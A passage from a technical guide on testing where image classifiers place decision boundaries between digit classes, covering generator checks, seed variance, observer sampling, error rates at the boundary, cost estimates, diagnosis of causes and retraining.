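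Suppose the margin of "4" over "9" falls by 2 for every tenth of the opening that closes. A displacement of −0.07 then corresponds to a margin of 1.4. If reconstruction alone lowers the margin by 1.4, it could explain the whole gap. If it lowers the margin by 0.2, it explains about 0.01 of the 0.07.

*PRISM* (2025), which uses a diffusion model to edit medical images, passed such a check because the classifier's scores for original and reconstructed images were almost identical. Reconstructions need this check even when they look good. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) describes a model that rebuilds ImageNet photographs from a classifier's scores. The results looked good, but an ordinary classifier gave only 49.3% of them the same class as the original, even when it had classified the original correctly. Scores contain much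 less information than a whole image, so most generators should do better.

Duan and colleagues compare the prediction for each generated image with the prediction for the original seed, so encoding and decoding may cause some of the prediction changes they count. Comparing with the prediction for a reconstruction of the unchanged seed instead would remove that effect.

Reconstruction tests only the ends of the path, so it can miss flaws that a generator produces only in the middle. The tester should therefore repeat the measurement with a second generator, preferably of a different kind. The settings of a single generator can also change the result. Merabishvili and colleagues raised their "fault rate" for one CIFAR-10 classifier from 4.72% to 13.5% by changing only the latent truncation.

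If one generator gives a displacement of −0.07 and the other gives 0, at least one of the results depends on the generator. If the results agree, the generators may still share a flaw, especially if they were trained on the same images. A few hand-drawn series would help rule this out. A classifier that reacts to image flaws people overlook has a robustness problem, which is worth reporting separately.

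The choice of path can be responsible for a gap that appears on one path between the classes but not on others. For example, a 4 can become a 9 because its upper strokes lean together or because a new stroke grows across the top. The tester should try both paths and find people's boundary on each. The displacements aren't directly comparable, because half-closed may mean something different on each path. The share of people who answer "9" at the classifier's boundary is a better common measure. It is 50% if the boundaries coincide, and about 20% in the example. If it is 20% when the strokes lean and 50% when a stroke grows, the report should describe a fault on one kind of path instead of averaging the two.

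Paths should also stay close to real images. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) mapped the predicted class across planes that each pass through three images in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* Planes through CIFAR-10 photographs contained several structured regions, but the planes were almost uniform when the researchers first shuffled the photographs' pixels. Training had evidently done little to shape the boundary so far from real images, so a crossing there is weak evidence of how the classifier separates two kinds of object.

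### Training the classifier again

If the gap remains after these checks, the tester can retrain the network with new random seeds and measure each copy on the same paths. If ten copies switch at 0.43 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the training procedure puts the boundary too early and another run is unlikely to help. If they average 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the procedure is right on average. The classifier under test, at 0.42, is then 1.4 standard deviations below the average, which is within the ordinary variation between runs. It still misreads the same 4s, but a copy trained with a different seed may read them correctly.

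Somepalli and colleagues measured how much such copies differ. They drew 500 sets of three CIFAR-10 training images and tested 2,500 points on the plane through each set. They compared five training runs for each design, and their reproducibility score is the share of points that two networks assign to the same class. The table shows the scores for three training methods. Adam and SGD are standard methods for adjusting a network's weights, and SAM is an addition that favours solutions where small changes to the weights raise the training loss only slightly.

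| Network | Adam | SGD | SGD with SAM | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.8% | 83.7% | 87.2% | 93.0% to 95.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.2% | 80.9% | 84.2% | 92.9% to 93.9% |
| Vision transformer | 69.6% | 75.1% | 75.2% | 70.9% to 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer | 67.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 82.0% to 82.2% |

Two ResNet-18 networks trained with SGD disagreed on about 16% of the points between images. Each misclassified 4.7% of ordinary test images, so they could disagree on at most 9.4% of those. The networks therefore disagreed more often on the points between images than they could have on the test images. However, the disagreement rate doesn't measure how far a boundary is displaced, because many of the points are far from any boundary and most are blends of three photographs that people might not recognise as anything.

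In the same study, convolutional networks such as ResNet and VGG divided the planes in similar ways, while transformers and MLP-Mixers differed from them and from each other. If retrained ResNets all show the gap, the tester can therefore try a transformer as a further control. If the gap disappears, it probably came from the network design; otherwise, the training data or the test itself is the more likely cause.

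Paiton and colleagues found that the curvature of the boundary was consistent across random seeds and network designs but changed with the training method. The consistency is reassuring about the boundary's general shape, but boundaries with the same curvature can lie in different places.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, show how these differences can affect patients' diagnoses. For each of 20 combinations of medical image set and network design, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. Only two of the 1,000 networks were significantly less accurate than the best of their group. Yet in each group, between 1.2% and 50% of the images received different diagnoses from different networks. Since all the other layers started from the same weights, fully independent training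 might produce larger differences.

Some disagreement between training runs is normal. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that, for well-calibrated networks, two runs disagree about as often as a single run is wrong. The images that all 50 networks got wrong are more worrying for a boundary test, because retraining with a new seed will probably not fix those errors.

Choosing the run with the best test accuracy won't reliably choose the best boundary. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that, after full training, the variance in true error between runs was about 20 times smaller than the variance in measured accuracy, so most of the apparent differences in quality came from the particular test set. Other properties vary far more than accuracy. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), the amount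 of robustness that a verifier could prove had a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten runs, with a gap of 83% between the best and the worst. By comparison, an earlier study of 50 ImageNet networks found a standard deviation of only 0.1% in accuracy.

*Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) compares training runs by the distribution of their margins instead of by accuracy. This is a useful first check, but two networks can have the same distribution and give small margins to different images, so a tester still needs to compare the networks' boundary crossings on each path.

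Retraining with new random seeds leaves the training images unchanged, so it doesn't show whether the gap would recur with a new collection of digits. To test that, the tester should do some of the retraining on different samples of the data. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) separates variation due to the training algorithm from variation due to the data, and measures variation due to the data by how well a network trained on part of it reproduces the original boundary.

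### Sampling images and observers together

A study with 20 starting images and 100 observers has 2,000 pairs of image and observer, but the measurements aren't independent. All the images made from the same starting 4 share its peculiarities, and an observer who expects a wide opening in a 4 will apply that standard to every series of images.

Let σ_s be the standard deviation of the displacement between starting images, σ_o the standard deviation between observers, and σ_e the remaining variation. With S starting images and O observers, the standard error of the average displacement is

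√(σ_s² ÷ S + σ_o² ÷ O + σ_e² ÷ (S × O)).

If the standard deviations are 0.06, 0.05 and 0.05, the standard error is about 0.014. Treating all 2,000 measurements as independent would give 0.002, making the interval about seven times too narrow. Money is better spent on more starting images than on more observers, because doubling the number of images reduces the standard error to 0.011, while doubling the number of observers barely changes it.

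When the data are less tidy than this, the tester can use the same resampling method as for a single series, but redraw the starting images as well as the observers each time, keeping each image's whole series together. This usually gives an interval that is slightly too wide, which is safer than one that is too narrow. If the claim is about the training procedure rather than one trained network, the tester should resample the training runs as well.

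Reporting only one source of variation can make a comparison look much more certain than it is. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) measured how closely networks resemble the human brain. The scores for one brain area had standard deviations of at most 0.002 across five training runs. But when the study accounted for the choice of images, the interval for the difference between an untrained and a trained network ran from −0.014 to 0.004.

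### Why about half of all boundary inputs are wrong

A classifier reported to get 48% of its boundary inputs wrong may not be faulty, because a perfect classifier could have the same result.

Consider real inputs from two overlapping classes, A and B, and let q be the share of Bs at the learned boundary. Just on the A side, the classifier answers "A" and is wrong about a share q of the inputs. Just on the B side, it answers "B" and is wrong about a share 1 − q. If a thin strip contains equally many inputs from both sides, its error rate is

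½q + ½(1 − q) = ½.

The result is one half for any value of q. If the classifier is calibrated, its probabilities match the actual frequencies. The classifier gives both classes 50% at the boundary, so q is also one half in that case. The classifier is wrong half the time there even if its boundary is optimal. The error rate can fall to zero only if the classes don't overlap and the boundary is exactly right.

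A high error rate among boundary inputs is not evidence of a fault. It also doesn't estimate the classifier's error rate in use, because the search selects inputs that are hard to classify.

Whether a measured gap is a fault depends on how evenly the errors are split between the two sides of the learned boundary. The table counts inputs within 0.1 of that boundary, using the earlier example of two normal distributions with an optimal boundary at 1.

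| Learned boundary | Errors just below it | Errors just above it | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 47.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 1.2 | 57.4% | 37.8% | 47.6% |
| 1.4 | 66.8% | 28.9% | 47.9% |

The overall error rate hardly changes, while the difference between the sides grows quickly. About 100 labeled inputs on each side would give an 80% chance of detecting the boundary at 1.2, whereas detecting it from overall accuracy took about 45,000 labeled inputs. The tester would have to run the classifier on about 4,000 random inputs to find those 200 near the boundary, but only the 200 would need labels.

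These inputs must come from actual use and be chosen only for their small margin, because a test generator doesn't produce As and Bs in their natural proportions. For generated images, people's answers can replace q. On the path from 4 to 9, about 20% of people disagree with the classifier just before its boundary and 80% just after it. The average is again 50%, but the difference between the two sides shows that the classifier switches too early.

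An even split is the right target only if both mistakes are equally bad. If missing a B is nine times as bad as wrongly predicting one, a classifier with the best boundary misclassifies 10% of the inputs just below the boundary and 90% of those just above it.

### How much the gap matters

A real displacement may still be unimportant if few inputs fall in the strip between the two boundaries, or if mistakes there are cheap. The yearly cost is roughly

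number of inputs × share in the strip × (share wrong now − share wrong if the boundary moved) × cost per error.

Suppose software reads two million digits a year and one in 10,000, or 200, falls in the strip between 0.42 and 0.49, where the classifier labels every digit "9". If the writers meant a 4 in two-thirds of these cases, moving the boundary would correct 133 errors and create 67 new ones, leaving about 67 fewer errors a year. At 50 cents per error in a postcode, the displaced boundary costs about $33 a year. At $200 per error in a payment, it costs about $13,000.

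A real digit doesn't come with a position on the path, so the tester can use the margin as a rough substitute when estimating the share in the strip. In the example, the classifier's margin of "9" over "4" is 1.4 at people's boundary. The tester can collect real digits that the classifier calls "9" by a margin below 1.4, with "4" as the runner-up, and have people label a random sample. The tester should repeat the estimate if the classifier is used in a new country or on a new form.

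Instead of moving the boundary, a system can send doubtful inputs to a person to check. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, distinguish two ways such a system can go wrong. It can send a correct prediction for review, which wastes an expert's time, or let an incorrect one through. If catching the errors in the strip took 2,000 reviews at 50 cents each, the $1,000 would be well spent for a classifier that handles payments but not for one that handles postcodes.

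Banerjee and colleagues choose inputs for review by combining the average margin of several equally accurate models with how much each model's output varies under small changes. This let far fewer errors through than checking a single model did, and needed only moderately more reviews. They caution that models can agree and all be wrong. This would happen if every training run put the boundary between 4 and 9 too early. In that case, the review rule should use the range of margins that the boundary test identified.

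### What the pattern of gaps suggests

If nearly every path shows a similar shift in the same direction, the class frequencies in the training data are a plausible cause. For a classifier whose outputs match those frequencies, four 9s for every 4 would add ln(4), or about 1.39, to the margin of "9" on ambiguous digits, which is very close to the 1.4 in the example. The tester can count the training labels, add 1.4 to the score for "4" and measure new paths. If the training data were balanced, or the correction fixes some paths and overshoots on others, something else is causing the shift. Dividing all the scores by a constant changes the classifier's confidence but won't correct the shift, because the scores still tie at the same inputs. The people who labeled the training data could also have caused a uniform shift by labeling nearly closed 4s as "9". Having new people relabel a sample of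 those images would test this.

A gap limited to one subgroup, such as slanted 4s, suggests that the training data contained too few examples of it or labeled them differently. However, a tester who examines 20 subgroups at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. The tester therefore needs to check that the gap reappears on new slanted 4s. People may also place the boundary differently for slanted digits, so the tester needs to measure their boundary on those digits separately. The best evidence that the training data caused the gap is that adding slanted 4s to it reduces the gap, while adding the same number of upright 4s doesn't.

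A ragged boundary crosses the same path several times, at places that change from one training run to the next. Somepalli and colleagues produced one by giving 20% of the training images random wrong labels and varying the width of a ResNet-18. They measured fragmentation by counting the separate class regions on a plane. Fragmentation was highest, and agreement between training runs lowest, at a width of about 10, where the network had barely enough capacity to fit its training data. At the standard width of 64, the boundary was smooth again.

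This supports a diagnosis of label errors combined with limited capacity, which the tester can check by correcting labels or training a wider network. But a smooth boundary isn't evidence of clean labels. Mislabeled images lay just inside small regions of the wrong class at a width of 10, but in the middle of larger, smoother regions at a width of 64. Label errors in a wide network may therefore look like a local shift.

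The boundary may also depend on a feature that shouldn't matter. If the classifier switches at 0.42 for thin strokes and 0.52 for thick ones, while people switch at 0.49 for both, it is using stroke thickness as evidence of a 9. Chen and colleagues' feature-aware generator changes one latent feature at a time to find such effects. A feature counts as spurious if changing it should not change the label but moves the class score by more than a set threshold. When the task was to tell whether a face wore glasses, changes to eyebrows, expression or sunlight lowered the classifier's confidence and sometimes changed its answer.

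It is difficult to edit an input so that only one thing changes. Chen and colleagues chose the most separable set of features in their generator, which scored 0.75 for separability against 0.54 for the alternative, but they acknowledge that the separation is imperfect. A tester should have people confirm that the edit left the relevant feature unchanged. Heat maps of the pixels that influenced a prediction are weaker evidence. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) warns that when two networks give the same answer, different heat maps don't prove that they work differently inside.

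### Does retraining on boundary inputs move the boundary?

The obvious repair is to add the misclassified boundary inputs to the training data with their human labels, but there is little evidence that this moves the boundary as intended.

Collins and colleagues trained two network designs on 7,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and 2,070 blends. The error in predicting how people label ordinary photographs was 2.02 without the blends and 2.11 with randomly labeled blends. All the sensible ways of labeling the blends did better. In a second experiment, they fitted a curve to people's answers for each pair of classes and used it to label all the blends during training. The error was then 1.16, compared with 1.15 for the standard labels. But they tested the networks on ordinary photographs, so they didn't find out whether the boundaries had moved closer to where people place them.

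Wei and colleagues' digit experiment is more relevant, because their networks' uncertainty matched people's disagreements much better after training on people's answers. Somepalli and colleagues also found that training a network on another network's outputs usually made its class regions more similar to that network's than normal training from the same initialisation did. Training can evidently move a boundary towards a chosen reference, at least when the reference supplies detailed outputs for many images.

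Repairing one part of the boundary can also change it elsewhere. In Paiton and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training flattened the boundary both near adversarial images and between ordinary test images. Similarly, a repair to the boundary between 4 and 9 may move the one between 9 and 7.

*In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators* (2024) reports that training the network further on data collected from the failures found in testing fixed more than 99% of them. This shows that the network could learn those cases, but it is weak evidence about failures the tests had not found, because a network can memorise individual images without moving its boundary much between them.

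Before any repair, the tester should divide the starting images into two groups and keep all images made from the same starting image in the same group. The first group supplies the training inputs, and the second is used only for testing. If the displacement shrinks from −0.07 to 0 on the first group but only to −0.05 on the second, most of the repair didn't generalise.

Retraining alone can also move the boundary, so the comparison should include several networks trained with the boundary inputs and several trained with the same number of extra ordinary images. The tester should also check ordinary accuracy and the boundaries with neighbouring classes. If the tester keeps adjusting the repair until results on the second group of starting images look good, the repair has been fitted to that group, and the final measurement needs new starting images.

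### Checklist for reading a boundary-test report

| Ask | What a good report contains |
|---|---|
| What is the reference boundary? | Its source, the width of any band, and confirmation that the testers fixed it before the search |
| What counts as a failure? | A wrong answer to a valid input, not merely a changed prediction |
| Who labeled the images? | The number of people per image, their options (including "none of these") and the answers on which they disagreed |
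| Could the generator be responsible? | Margins before and after reconstruction, and results from a second generator |
| Does the gap depend on the path? | Separate results for several paths, each with its own reference boundary |
| How many training runs were there? | The displacement of the classifier under test and the spread across retrained copies |
| What does the interval cover? | Variation between starting images and between observers |
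| Is there an error rate for boundary inputs? | Errors on each side of the boundary, with no claim that the total predicts errors in use |
| Does the gap matter? | The share of real inputs in the strip and the cost of each mistake |
| What supports the diagnosis? | An experiment that changes the suspected cause and measures the gap again |
| Did a repair work? | Results on new starting images, compared with retraining that left out the boundary inputs |
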